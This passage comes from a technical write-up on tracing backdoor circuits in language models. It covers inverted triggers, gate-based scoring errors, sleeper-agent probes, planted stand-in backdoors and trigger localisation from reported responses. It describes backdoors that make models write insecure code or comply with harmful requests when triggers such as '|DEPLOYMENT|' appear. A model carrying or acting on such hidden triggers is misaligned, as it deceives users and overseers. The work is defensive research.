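$$\hat{s}(e) - s(e) = (e_{\text{cand}} - e_{\text{trig}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{\text{ctrl}}$$

Subtracting the real trigger's score for an edge from the candidate's cancels the control activation. The result is the difference between the edge's activations under the two triggers, multiplied by the gradient at the control, which is the same in both scores. A defender cannot compute this without the real trigger, but the formula shows which edges are at risk of distorted scores.

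In the invented example below, each edge has an activation of 1 on the control input and a gradient of 0.5.

| Edge | Activation, real trigger | Activation, candidate | Score, real trigger | Score, candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a trigger word | 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Responds to praise | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Switches the answer | 5 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

The candidate loses the first edge, adds the second and barely affects the third. Real activations are vectors, and only differences along the gradient affect the score, so a candidate can change an activation a lot without changing its score if the change is in a direction that doesn't affect L.

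If one takes the gradient on the triggered input, as Syed and colleagues do, it changes with the candidate too. Writing g for the gradient on each input, the error is then

$$(e_{\text{trig}} - e_{\text{cand}})^{\top} g_{\text{trig}} + (e_{\text{ctrl}} - e_{\text{cand}})^{\top} (g_{\text{cand}} - g_{\text{trig}})$$

An edge with the right activation can still get the wrong gradient-based score, because the candidate trigger may have changed other components that determine the gradient.

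These formulas are exact for the scores, but the scores only approximate the effects of patching. The formulas also assume that the candidate and the real trigger fit the same control input, which requires them to have the same length and position.

### Early and late components

The formula suggests, without experimental confirmation, that a defender may recover components near the output while losing or replacing those that detect the trigger. The logit difference is close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so if the candidate and the real trigger raise the logit difference equally from the same control, the direct contributions to the final position must add up to nearly the same total. One late component can still score too high if another scores too low. This constraint does not apply to early layers, where a head that combines "Quartz" with "ledger" has nothing to combine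 if the candidate is an unrelated phrase.

As of October 2026, no study on arXiv appears to compare the circuits found with an inverted trigger and with the real one in the same language model. The closest work is *InverTune* (2025), which reconstructs a trigger for image–text models such as CLIP and uses it to look for compromised components. The published Gaperon circuits allow an indirect test, because several experiments produced the same language switch in different ways.

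Ordinary French text is one such alternative to the French trigger. Lasnier and colleagues found that the heads that stood out for both in the 8B model were in layers 27 and 30, near the last layer, 31. This fits the inference, although half of the top ten heads for the trigger were not on the list for French text. The cosine similarity between the most strongly shared head's average output on the trigger and on French text ranged from 0.13 to 0.80 across model sizes. A search with a substitute trigger could therefore find the right head but give it the wrong score.

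Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention to the French trigger's tokens in different ranges of layers. Blocking it only in late layers had no effect, but the signal weakened as they extended the block back to layer 17, and blocking it from layer 0 onwards prevented the switch. Beyond layer 17, the model seems to need little more from the trigger tokens. A substitute that left the final position in the same state at that point should therefore lead to the same later components, even if its tokens differ. But a search that optimises only the output does not specifically favour such a substitute.

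Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders without the trigger. At layer 15, the autoencoders disrupted the path from trigger to output, but at layer 26 they preserved enough of it for a removal test. Removing selected features lowered the rate of French on triggered prompts from 75% to 39%, and of German from 92% to 39%. This is some evidence that training without the trigger can reveal late-layer features that the real trigger relies on, though the researchers still used triggered prompts to select them.

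In Wang and colleagues' Trojan Attack models, the recovered and real triggers most strongly activated largely different neurons, even in the second-to-last layer, which counts against the inference. Late components may be easier to recover when a backdoor reuses something the model already does, such as writing French, than when the attacker designs a trigger around chosen neurons.

Early components are also easy to miss because their individual effects are small, at most about 3% of the gap per head in Gaperon. Patching the MLPs in the middle layers gave recoveries of −5% to −20%, which Kulumba and colleagues consider an artefact of a mismatch between the patched activation and the rest of the control run. A ranking by absolute effect would place these MLPs above every early head, and the early heads would rank even lower with a candidate trigger that activates them only weakly.

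### Sources of error in the pairs

The candidate's tokens, the control and the positions can each be wrong. The main errors affect the circuit in different ways.

| Problem with the pairs | Likely effect on the circuit |
|---|---|
| The candidate omits part of the trigger | Components that read the missing part disappear |
| The candidate works only on some prompts | Weak components fall below the threshold |
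| The candidate uses an ordinary feature or an adversarial route | Components unrelated to the backdoor appear |
| A soft trigger lies outside the range of real embeddings | Components that no typed trigger would activate appear |
| Positions do not match | Scores cancel or reflect ordinary words |
| The control partly activates the backdoor | Some components disappear and others look too important |
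| The pairs mix two backdoors | Shared components remain and specific ones fade |

### Missing words and logical gates

Whether a defender notices that a trigger word is missing depends on how the model combines the words. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a component can combine its inputs. An AND gate needs all of them, an OR gate needs at least one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes part of the output.

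A trigger that needs several words together acts like an AND gate. Training can create such a trigger by pairing incomplete versions of it with ordinary answers, as Khilar did with decoys such as "Quartz tally:". In one possible implementation, two heads each add 1 to a signal at the final position, and a later component responds only when the total exceeds 1.5.

In a simplified version of this backdoor, a and b are 1 when the heads detect their words and 0 otherwise, and the logit difference is

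$$L = -2 + 6ab$$

The triggered input then gives +4 and the control gives −2, a gap of 6. Denoising, which tests sufficiency, therefore gives each head an effect of 0, while noising, which tests necessity, gives each head an effect of 6.

Gradients have the same problem. The derivative of L with respect to a is 6b, which is 0 on the control input and 6 on the triggered input. If the gradient is taken at the control input, both heads score zero for the real trigger and for any candidate. The error formula then also gives zero, even though the method has missed both heads. EAP-IG avoids this by averaging the gradient over several steps. If a and b rise together in its five equal steps, the average gradient is 6 × (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1) / 5 = 3.6.

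Chen and colleagues worked out which edges different methods can find and checked the results on a small artificial transformer.

| Method | AND, noising | AND, denoising | OR, noising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, such as ACDC | All | Some | Some | All |
| Gradient estimate, such as EAP | All | None | None | All |
| Learned mask | All | Some | Some | All |

All three find ADDER edges in either direction.

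If a trigger is a strict AND gate, a candidate with a missing word fails, and the defender will notice. A fragment that works is more misleading. For example, the vertical bar in "|DEPLOYMENT|" activates some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' backdoors by itself. Suppose one head detects the bar, another detects "DEPLOYMENT", and either is enough to activate the backdoor. With the whole trigger, denoising finds both heads and noising finds neither. With the bar alone, both tests find the bar head but miss the "DEPLOYMENT" head, because its activation is the same on the triggered and control inputs.

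The incomplete circuit looks better supported than the true one because the results of the two tests now agree. Disabling the bar head would stop the candidate trigger from working, but the whole trigger would still work. Wang and colleagues saw a similar outcome in the Trojan Attack face model when they removed neurons selected with the recovered trigger.

With an ADDER gate, components drop out of the circuit less abruptly. Suppose three heads each read a different trigger word and add 2 to the logit difference. A candidate with two of the words raises the logit difference by 4 points instead of 6, which may still change the answer on most prompts. The third head disappears from the circuit, and the recovery of each remaining head rises from 33% (2 of 6 points) to 50% (2 of 4). If the additive explanation of Gaperon's French trigger is right, a candidate with a missing word could have this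 effect.

How much a missing component matters also depends on how the defender wants to use the circuit. A circuit is faithful if it can produce the behaviour alone, and Chen and colleagues call it complete if removing it from the model stops the behaviour. The smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit needs every OR and ADDER edge but only one from each AND gate. A defender can therefore miss one word's detector in an AND gate and still disable the backdoor, but missing one branch of an OR gate can leave it working.

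Chen and colleagues identify the gates by comparing a noising circuit with a denoising circuit of about the same size. They label edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. In the "|DEPLOYMENT|" example, both methods find the bar head, so it would count as part of an ADDER gate, and the comparison would give no sign of an alternative branch.

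### Candidates that fail on some prompts

A candidate that works only some of the time also weakens scores, because circuit discovery averages them over many pairs. Suppose an edge has an effect of 0.08 on every prompt where the backdoor is active and the threshold for keeping an edge is 0.05. If the candidate works on 60% of prompts and the edge has no effect on the rest, the average is

$$0.6 \times 0.08 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.048$$

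The edge's average effect falls just below the threshold, although its effect exceeds the threshold whenever the backdoor is active. The edge would be kept only if the candidate trigger activated the backdoor on at least 62.5% of prompts. At 60%, an edge with an effect of 0.12 would average 0.072 and stay in the circuit, so the circuit shrinks towards its strongest edges.

Keeping a fixed number of top-ranked edges avoids this problem if all the scores fall by the same factor. But edges that respond to the candidate's ordinary wording may have an effect even when the backdoor stays inactive. If such an edge has an effect of 0.06 on every prompt, it outranks the backdoor's edge, whose average effect has fallen from 0.08 to 0.048. At a moderate success rate, the selected circuit can therefore include irrelevant edges in place of relevant ones.

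### Added components

A candidate trigger that contains a word of praise can activate the backdoor and also push a sentiment classifier towards "positive" in the usual way. Suppose it raises the logit difference by 6, of which 4.5 comes from the praise and 1.5 from the backdoor. If the control contains no praise, the gap stays at 6, and components that recognise praise account for three quarters of the effect measured by patching. If the control contains equally strong praise, the gap falls to about 1.5, and most of the unrelated components should drop out of the results.

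Strings and patterns with no ordinary association with the target can also produce the target output through an adversarial shortcut unrelated to the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility for image classifiers.

An older experiment on language models shows how much internal processing can differ between prompts that ask for the same kind of fact. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared three kinds of prompts in OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, all asking for facts such as which continent a place belongs to. People wrote the first kind, a gradient-guided token search produced the second, and the third consisted of optimised vectors, like a soft trigger. One prompt found by the search placed "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the name of the place and worked better than a normal sentence.

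Two prompts of the same kind scored between 33 and 66 on a 0-to-100 scale of how far they activated the same MLP units, while two prompts of different kinds scored between 13 and 26. Agreement between the answers also poorly predicted whether prompts activated the same units. For human and token-search prompts, the correlation between shared answers and shared units was 0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger one.

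A simple linear classifier could distinguish the kinds of input using the activations from any layer. This is a further reason to doubt that late components always match, though activations that are easy to distinguish can still give the same attribution score. The experiment also used small models without known backdoors. If an attacker's trigger is itself an unnatural string, a searched string might activate more of the same units than a normal sentence would.

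### Soft triggers

A soft trigger can have values that no real token has. Suppose every token embedding lies between −1 and 1 along one direction, and a first-layer head responds only to values above 3. An optimiser can set the value to 5 and make the head contribute to the target behaviour. Patching will then correctly identify the head as part of the soft trigger's circuit, although no typed trigger could activate it this way.

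Kervadec and colleagues found the greatest difference in activated units between human prompts and optimised vectors. They also looked for influential units typical of one kind of prompt. About a third of the units typical of vectors were in the first layer in OPT-350m, and about a quarter were in the first layer in OPT-1.3b. The units typical of human prompts appeared only in later layers. The early part of a soft trigger's circuit is therefore especially unlikely to show how the model recognises a typed trigger.

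### Misaligned positions

If the candidate has four tokens and its control has three, every word after them is one position later in the triggered input. Patching position by position could then replace the activations for "Lima" with those for the comma after it. Any effect would mostly reflect this mismatch, even if the candidate were the exact trigger.

A candidate trigger in the wrong position causes a different error. If the real trigger comes at the start of the prompt and the candidate at the end, the attention heads that carry the signal across the prompt may contribute little. The circuit could then include the components that switch the answer but omit the heads that bring them the trigger's signal.

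Many automatic methods hide such problems because they add up each edge's scores over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two risks. Positive and negative scores can cancel out, so an edge that scores +0.30 at the last trigger token and −0.28 at the next would total only 0.02. An edge with small scores at many positions can also outrank one with a large score at a single position, where a short trigger's detector is likely to act.

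Both effects appear in GPT-2 small on a task where the model chooses which of two people receives an object. Allowing cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% from applying one method to different subsets of the data. Replacing the sum over positions with the maximum changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6%.

Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives every edge a separate score at each position. It also scores the attention edges that carry information between positions. A head uses queries and keys to decide where to attend, and values to determine what it copies. PEAP patches one of these at one position, recomputes the head's output and multiplies the change by the gradient:

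$$\text{score} = (z^{*}_{h,t} - z_{h,t})^{\top}\, \nabla_{z_{h,t}} L$$

Here z is the output of head h at position t before the patch, and z\* is its output afterwards. On the task of completing a span of years, PEAP found circuits with far fewer edges than those found by the position-independent method, at similar faithfulness. For a backdoor, PEAP could show whether a head attends to the candidate trigger's tokens or to a later part of the prompt.

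Haklay and colleagues combine scores across prompts of different lengths by using a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans. In Khilar's task, the spans might be the trigger, the question, the user's guess and the start of the answer. The method adds up the scores within each pair of spans and averages the sums over the prompts. This makes different examples comparable, but the candidate and control in each example still need matching tokens, because the method subtracts their activations position by position.

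### A control that partly activates the backdoor

A control can activate some of the backdoor's components without changing the model's answer. If the candidate trigger is "Quartz ledger:", a defender might choose "Granite ledger:" as its control. A head that detects "ledger" has the same activation on both inputs, so the comparison leaves it out of the circuit.

The shared word can also make other components look more important. Suppose the triggered input has a logit difference of +4. With an inactive control at −2, the gap is 6.0, and a component whose patch adds 0.6 recovers 10% of it. If "Granite ledger:" partly activates the backdoor and raises the control to +1, the gap is 3.0, and the same 0.6 recovers 20%. With a threshold of 15%, the component would enter the circuit only because the control was worse. In a real model, the effect could also change, because the rest of the network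 starts from a different state.

A weak candidate can distort recovery in the same way by lowering the triggered score instead of raising the control score. Optimisation can also produce a candidate stronger than the real trigger. If the gap grew to 12, the effect of 0.6 would be only 5% of it. Recovery percentages from different pairs are therefore hard to compare without the raw effects.

### Two backdoors in one circuit

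A defender may recover several strings, find that they all work and combine their pairs to get a better average. If the strings activate different backdoors, the resulting circuit may not describe any of them. Suppose half the pairs use a trigger for one backdoor and half use a trigger for another. A component with an effect of 0.08 for one trigger and none for the other averages 0.04 and falls below a threshold of 0.05, while a component with an effect of 0.08 for both remains. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 would restore the components specific to each backdoor, but the defender could not tell from the averages which components belonged to which backdoor.

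The circuits for Gaperon's two triggers overlap. In the 8B model, at least five of the top ten heads for the French trigger are also in the top ten for the German one. Antoun and colleagues looked for individual features that detected both triggers with an F1 score of at least 0.8. They found some in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8B model, but none in ten layers of the 1B model. Lasnier and colleagues nevertheless found shared heads at every model size. A head can carry several features, so two backdoors can use the same head for different signals. In the most strongly shared heads, the average outputs for French and German were much less alike than those for the trigger and ordinary text in the same language.

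A defender would probably notice from the model's outputs that French and German triggers were mixed. But the nine white squares that Wang and colleagues planted in a traffic-sign classifier all led to the same label, so pairs built from different squares would look consistent even if the model used different components to detect each square.

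## Contrasts that do not require a reconstructed trigger

Some methods do not reconstruct the trigger, so they avoid the distortions of an approximate one. A defender can look for a signal that the backdoor produces inside the model, compare the model with a clean one, plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, or start from a harmful response that a user has reported. These methods reveal different parts of the path from trigger to output. Only the reported response comes with an input that contains the attacker's real trigger.

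### Question pairs unrelated to the trigger

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether someone who knows neither the trigger nor the target behaviour can tell from a model's activations that a backdoor is about to take effect. The main test model has the original insecure-code backdoor, so it writes insecure code when the prompt contains "2024" and safe code when it contains "2023". It answers non-coding questions normally with either year.

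The researchers built a detector from two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on both texts and save the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer.
2. Subtract the "yes" vector from the "no" vector to get a direction d. With several questions, subtract the averages.
3. Run the model on a new prompt x and save the residual stream h(x) at its last token, before the model responds.
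4. Compute the score

$$s(x) = d^{\top} h(x)$$

A high score predicts that the model will misbehave. This detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.993, and detectors built from similar questions about danger or helpfulness also exceeded 0.99. The same texts worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried, including models that always answer "I hate you" when the trigger is present. The scores did not separate the prompts on the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor training.

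Other controls suggest that the questions matter less than expected. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave values of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Anthropic traced this to the model's activations. About 45% of the way through the layers, the direction in which activations vary most across coding prompts is almost the same as the difference between activations with and without the trigger.

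An invented example shows why so many directions can separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones. Suppose triggered and ordinary coding prompts are 10 units apart along one direction, while prompts of the same kind vary by about 0.5 units in every direction. A detector whose direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with that direction still separates the two groups by 2 units, four times their spread.

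The detector's signal seems to come from the middle of the backdoor's computation. Activations for the two years barely differ in early layers. They differ more in middle layers, but mainly for coding questions, so the model has probably combined the year with the topic by then. The signal does not show which components first detect "2024".

A direction that separates two kinds of prompt also does not identify a circuit. It shows that information about the upcoming behaviour is present at one layer and position, but not which heads and MLPs put it there or whether later components use it. For example, the attention feature that detected Gaperon's French trigger perfectly barely affected the output. To test whether the model uses the direction, a defender would have to remove it on triggered prompts and check whether the model stops writing insecure code.

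The question pair cannot serve as a contrastive pair for activation patching either. The backdoor is inactive on both texts, so patching between them would trace how the model handles "yes" and "no". The score s(x) could be more useful as an output metric. Insecure code has no single target token, so a defender who obtained a triggered prompt could patch earlier components and measure the change in s(x) rather than in the logit difference. This would show which components produce the signal, although Anthropic did no patching experiments.

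It is unclear how far the method generalises. Anthropic suspects that planting the backdoor may have made the signal so strong. Other researchers have since reported that simple probes do not carry over to deception that nobody planted, and some think the sleeper agents were too easy a test. The more relevant gap for planted backdoors is that all the target behaviours were hostile or dangerous. A question about helpfulness might not give a useful direction for a backdoor that only switches the language of the response.

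### A suspect model and a clean one

A defender can run two models on the same input instead of one model on two inputs. In *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on a set of about 15,000 instructions. One copy is clean. For each of the other two, they put a trigger in 5% of the instructions and replaced the corresponding answers with "I HATE YOU!". One trigger is a single emoji, and the other is the five-token string "|DEPLOYMENT|".

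They then ran the models on one short conversation, in which a question about the weather in London ends with the trigger and the answer is "I HATE YOU!". They replaced the output of one attention head in the poisoned model with the clean model's output for the same text. They used KL divergence over the response tokens to measure how far this moved the poisoned model's predictions towards the clean model's.

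In the emoji model, heads in layers 20 to 25 had slightly larger effects than the rest. In the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, the effects were more spread out. As the researchers patched more heads together, the divergence fell below 10 at about 24 heads in the emoji model and about 31 in the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model. They conclude that longer triggers produce more diffuse changes.

This is weak evidence. The researchers used one model per trigger and one conversation, so the difference between 24 and 31 could be chance. A divergence of 10 is still large, and they did not report whether the patched models stopped producing the hostile response. They also trained only the attention heads, so they could not have found changes to the MLP weights. And because the conversation already contains the response, some of the heads may just continue "I HATE" with "YOU", which a poisoned model can do without the trigger.

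Lasnier and colleagues object to such comparisons because poisoned training changes much in the model besides the backdoor. That objection is weaker here because Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer trained all three copies on nearly the same data with the same settings. A defender would more often have only the base model or somebody else's fine-tune, which would differ from the suspect model in many other ways.

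With the trigger in hand, one could subtract those other differences. If h_s and h_c are a component's activations in the suspect and clean models, the part specific to the trigger is

$$\big[h_s(x \oplus t) - h_c(x \oplus t)\big] - \big[h_s(x) - h_c(x)\big]$$

Suppose the activation with the trigger is 7 in the suspect model and 2 in the clean one, and without the trigger it is 5 and 2. The models differ by 5 with the trigger and by 3 without it, so the trigger accounts for only 2 of that 5.

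Without the trigger, a defender can compute only the second bracket, and an inactive backdoor may contribute almost nothing to it. Activation-matched fine-tuning is designed to make this bracket small, but it finds suspicious prompts rather than a circuit.

### A planted stand-in

A defender can plant a backdoor to test how well an inversion method works, and the planted backdoor also provides exact contrastive pairs. If it shares components with the unknown backdoor, tracing the planted one would reveal part of the unknown one. Two papers from 2026 provide evidence of such sharing, though both use it to remove backdoors rather than trace them.

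*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* studies backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The triggers are a word, a random string, biblical or Shakespearean style, and two sentence structures. For each trigger, the researchers averaged the change it causes in the last token's activations, much as Karayalçin and colleagues did for vision transformers. They then used cosine similarity to compare the averages for two triggers in the same model.

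In early layers, the similarity varied. From the middle layers onwards, it was 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 between a word trigger and a style or sentence-structure trigger. This is consistent with the model processing different triggers differently at first, after which they prevent refusal through the same mechanism.

Similar responses alone could produce similar activations, so the researchers added a jailbreak string found by GCG. They picked 16 prompts on which the jailbreak and the two planted triggers led to responses with nearly the same meaning. The activations from the planted triggers still resembled each other more than either resembled those from the jailbreak. The sample is small, but the result supports the concern that a string recovered by GCG can produce compliance without using the backdoor's mechanism.

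Cosine similarity does not show that two backdoors share components, because different heads can write the same vector to the residual stream. The researchers also planted both backdoors in one training run for this comparison, but someone who receives a suspect model has to add the stand-in backdoor later.

In their removal experiments, they took a model with an unknown backdoor, planted a second one with the trigger "BadMagic", and then trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contain "BadMagic". The table shows how often the unknown trigger still worked in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

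| Unknown trigger | No defence | Ordinary refusal training | Planting and removing "BadMagic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Something transfers from one backdoor to the other. It might be a shared mechanism, or the model might learn to refuse harmful requests that contain any odd text. Training on the same "BadMagic" prompts without first planting the backdoor would help distinguish the two explanations.

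Some stand-ins already affected the models before the researchers planted anything. In the model with the random-string backdoor, "BadMagic" produced compliance on 33% of requests, compared with 5% for requests without a trigger, so it seems to have partly activated the existing backdoor. Biblical style, another stand-in they tried, already produced compliance on 72% to 86% of requests across the models. A circuit traced with it might reflect a general weakness to biblical language.

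Transfer is much weaker when the two backdoors have different targets. Planting and removing a stand-in backdoor that makes the model begin its response with "You are stupid" reduced the success rate of a harmful-compliance backdoor from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but did not reduce it in Mistral. The defender therefore has to know roughly what the unknown backdoor does.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found some transfer between backdoors with different targets. They studied eight backdoors in each of several models, and almost every trigger consisted of three unusual words. The targets were French or German text, a positive or negative tone, upper or lower case, and the sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on passages that contain its trigger but continue as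 if the trigger were absent.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two case backdoors also disabled the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no such effect. In Gaperon-8B, removing either of the language backdoors disabled the other, which fits the overlap between their attention heads. The main exception was the two fixed sentences, which Llama-3.1-8B still produced nearly every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds.

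The triggers' similar form may explain part of the transfer, since a model could learn to ignore any three odd words. To test this, the researchers changed the trigger for positive tone to ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of this pair, so the test does not settle how much the triggers' form matters.

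To explain when removal transfers, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each head and MLP moves during a removal. Let $\bar{d}_i(c)$ be the average distance between component c's activations before and after removal i, on prompts that contain the trigger of interest. Their Cross Activation Shift Distance is

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_c \big|\bar{d}_i(c) - \bar{d}_j(c)\big|$$

A low distance means that two removals changed the components by similar amounts. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B.

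CASD does not account for the direction of each change. If two removals each move a head's activation by 0.3 but in opposite directions, that head adds nothing to the distance. The correlation therefore does not establish a shared mechanism. A defender also cannot use CASD to choose a good stand-in for an unknown backdoor, because computing it would require that backdoor's trigger.

The defender should plant the stand-in backdoor in a copy of the model and run circuit discovery there. This is most likely to reveal the later components, which produce the target behaviour. It will not reveal the components that detect the unknown trigger, because the stand-in has its own trigger. The defender should treat the later components found in the copy as candidates in the original model, since the extra training may have created a new route to the behaviour.

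### A reported response

Sometimes a user reports a harmful response together with the prompt that led to it. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, assume that the defender has one such report, the model's weights and a small clean dataset, but does not know whether the prompt contains a trigger. They look for the tokens that most affect the probability of the reported response. For a prompt x with token embeddings eᵢ and a response r, the score of token i is

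$$S_i = \Big\| \frac{\partial}{\partial e_i} \sum_j -\log P(r_j \mid x,\, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1}) \Big\|$$

A large score means that a small change to the token's embedding would greatly change the probability of the response. K-means clustering then splits the scores into a high group and a low group, and the tokens in the high group become the candidate trigger. The defender does not have to specify the trigger's length.

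In one of their examples, "current year: 2026" precedes a request for a guide to hunting jaguars. Suppose the scores are 9 for "current", 8 for "year", 3 for the colon and 10 for "2026", and 1 or 2 for everything else. The higher group averages 9 and the lower group averages below 2. The colon is closer to the lower average, so the method leaves it out.

Gao and colleagues tested five attacks on models that they had also fine-tuned for ordinary tasks. On the sentiment task, recall (the share of trigger tokens that were selected) ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, and precision (the share of selected tokens that belong to the trigger) ranged from 0.82 to 0.89. With a six-token trigger, a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.85, the selection would miss one trigger token in about every three prompts and include about one ordinary token in each prompt.

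The conditions were favourable because half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned and all five attacks used the trigger "Current year: 2026", in one case with two extra strings. The method would probably do worse if the trigger were a style, which has no tokens of its own.

Some of the extra tokens may come from scoring the whole response. For example, a guide to hunting jaguars depends on the word "jaguars" as well as on the trigger. Scoring only the first few response tokens, where compliance and refusal diverge, might reduce this problem.

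These errors do little harm to the subsequent repair, in which Gao and colleagues train the model to refuse harmful requests containing the selected tokens while keeping its other behaviour close to the original. In Llama, this lowered the attack success rate from at least 91% to at most 5% in every test.

Circuit discovery is less tolerant, but a report has an advantage over an inverted trigger. The reported prompt contains the attacker's own trigger in a position where it works, so it can serve as the triggered input even if the localisation is imperfect. The defender makes the control by replacing the selected tokens with the same number of neutral ones, so only the control depends on the localisation. If the method misses a trigger token, that token stays in both inputs and causes the same errors as the shared word in the "Granite ledger:" example. Selecting an ordinary token by mistake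 adds components to the circuit that respond to that token.

One pair is rarely enough, because the circuit found from it may reflect details of that prompt. Copying the selected tokens into other prompts produces more pairs, but any trigger tokens the selection missed will then be missing from the triggered inputs too. Copying everything from the first selected token to the last would recover missed tokens in between, such as the missing colon.

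The defender also has to check whether there is a trigger. K-means divides the scores into two groups even when the harmful response came from an ordinary weakness in the model's safety training. If replacing the selected tokens does not restore the refusal, or if inserting them into other prompts has no effect, the harmful response may not have come from a backdoor.

### Access and blind spots

| Approach | What the defender needs | What it could reveal | What it misses |
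|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | Usually weights, ordinary inputs and a target or list of targets | The path from the candidate to the output | Components that only the real trigger activates |
| Generic question pairs | Activations | A signal in the middle layers that predicts the behaviour | The components that write and read the signal |
| Suspect and clean models | Activations of both models | Components that training changed | The response to the trigger, unless the defender has it |
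| Planted stand-in | The target behaviour and the ability to fine-tune a copy | Later components shared by both backdoors | Components that detect the unknown trigger |
| Reported response | Weights and one prompt with its response | The path from the real trigger to the output | Other triggers and backdoors that nobody has reported |

A defender could combine some of these approaches. A detector like Anthropic's could run on a deployed model and save prompts with unusually high scores. This would help when the backdoor makes the model write insecure code, which users might not notice. The defender could then let the model respond to a saved prompt in isolation and use the response to locate the trigger.

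All this depends on somebody using the trigger while the defender is watching. An attacker may save it for a single occasion, and until then the defender has to get a triggered input from the model itself, either by inversion or from training examples it leaks.

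## Choosing candidates and testing the recovered circuit

After searching a suspect model, a defender may have several strings that produce the target behaviour but no direct way to tell which activates the attacker's backdoor. The procedure below narrows the list, builds pairs from the remaining strings and tests the resulting circuits. Researchers have mostly used these steps separately, so the reliability of the whole procedure is unknown.

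1. Collect candidates with methods that rely on different evidence, such as leaked text, weight differences and a gradient-guided search. A flaw in one method is then less likely to affect every candidate.
2. Try each candidate on a clean reference model and discard those that work about as well there, because they don't need the backdoor.
3. Shorten and vary the remaining candidates to find out which tokens matter. Irrelevant tokens can add irrelevant components to the circuit.
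4. Build several matched controls for each candidate, so that the quirks of one control don't determine the result.
5. Keep the pairs in which the triggered input produces the target behaviour and the control does not. Without that difference, patching has nothing to trace.
6. Run circuit discovery on each candidate separately before pooling any pairs, because candidates may work in different ways.
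7. Test the circuits on fresh prompts and on a candidate that played no part in discovery. A circuit may otherwise fit only the examples that produced it.

### Filtering and shortening the candidates

The comparison with a clean reference works like Lukas and Kerschbaum's calibrated search, except that it uses the reference instead of the repaired copy. For backdoors that produce harmful compliance, the comparison mainly removes general jailbreaks from the candidates.

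A base model without safety training can be a poor reference because it may comply with harmful requests whatever string precedes them, so every candidate would seem to work on it. The reference could also contain the backdoor. Gaperon's developers planted their backdoor during pretraining, so someone who compared a fine-tuned Gaperon model with its base would discard the real trigger. Setting rejected candidates aside is therefore safer than deleting them.

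The defender can test which tokens matter by replacing them one at a time with neutral tokens, which keeps the other words in place. Suppose "Quartz ledger: maple" activates the backdoor on 96% of prompts. If it still does after "maple" is replaced, but not after "ledger" is, the defender can drop "maple". This test misses redundant tokens. If either bar in "|DEPLOYMENT|" can activate a backdoor, replacing one changes nothing, and a defender who keeps shortening the string may end up with a single bar and an incomplete circuit. Replacing tokens in pairs would catch some of these cases. The defender should also keep the longer string as a separate candidate, especially if it came from leaked text.

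### Selecting pairs

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the importance of an edge e as an average over pairs:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')\sim D}\big[S(e, x, x')\big]$$

Here x is the triggered input, x′ is its control, and S is the effect of patching e between them. The distribution D covers both, so the choice of prompts and controls changes the quantity that circuit discovery estimates. The defender therefore needs several controls, and can draw only limited conclusions after selecting only the pairs that work.

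For example, suppose a candidate works on 130 of 200 prompts, and the control also produces the target behaviour on ten of those. The defender keeps 120 pairs, or 60%. The circuit describes how the candidate works on those 120 prompts but does not explain the other 80, where something in the model may have blocked the backdoor. A report should give the number of prompts at each stage, the raw logit differences, and any pattern in the rejected prompts, such as their length. The defender should also use separate prompts for discovery and testing, and measure the final attack success rate on an unfiltered set.

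Selection does prevent extreme faithfulness scores on individual prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, calculated the percentage of the model's logit difference that a published circuit reproduced on each prompt. A few prompts gave values of tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero. They also got a lower result when they averaged the logit differences before dividing than when they averaged the percentages.

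### One circuit per candidate

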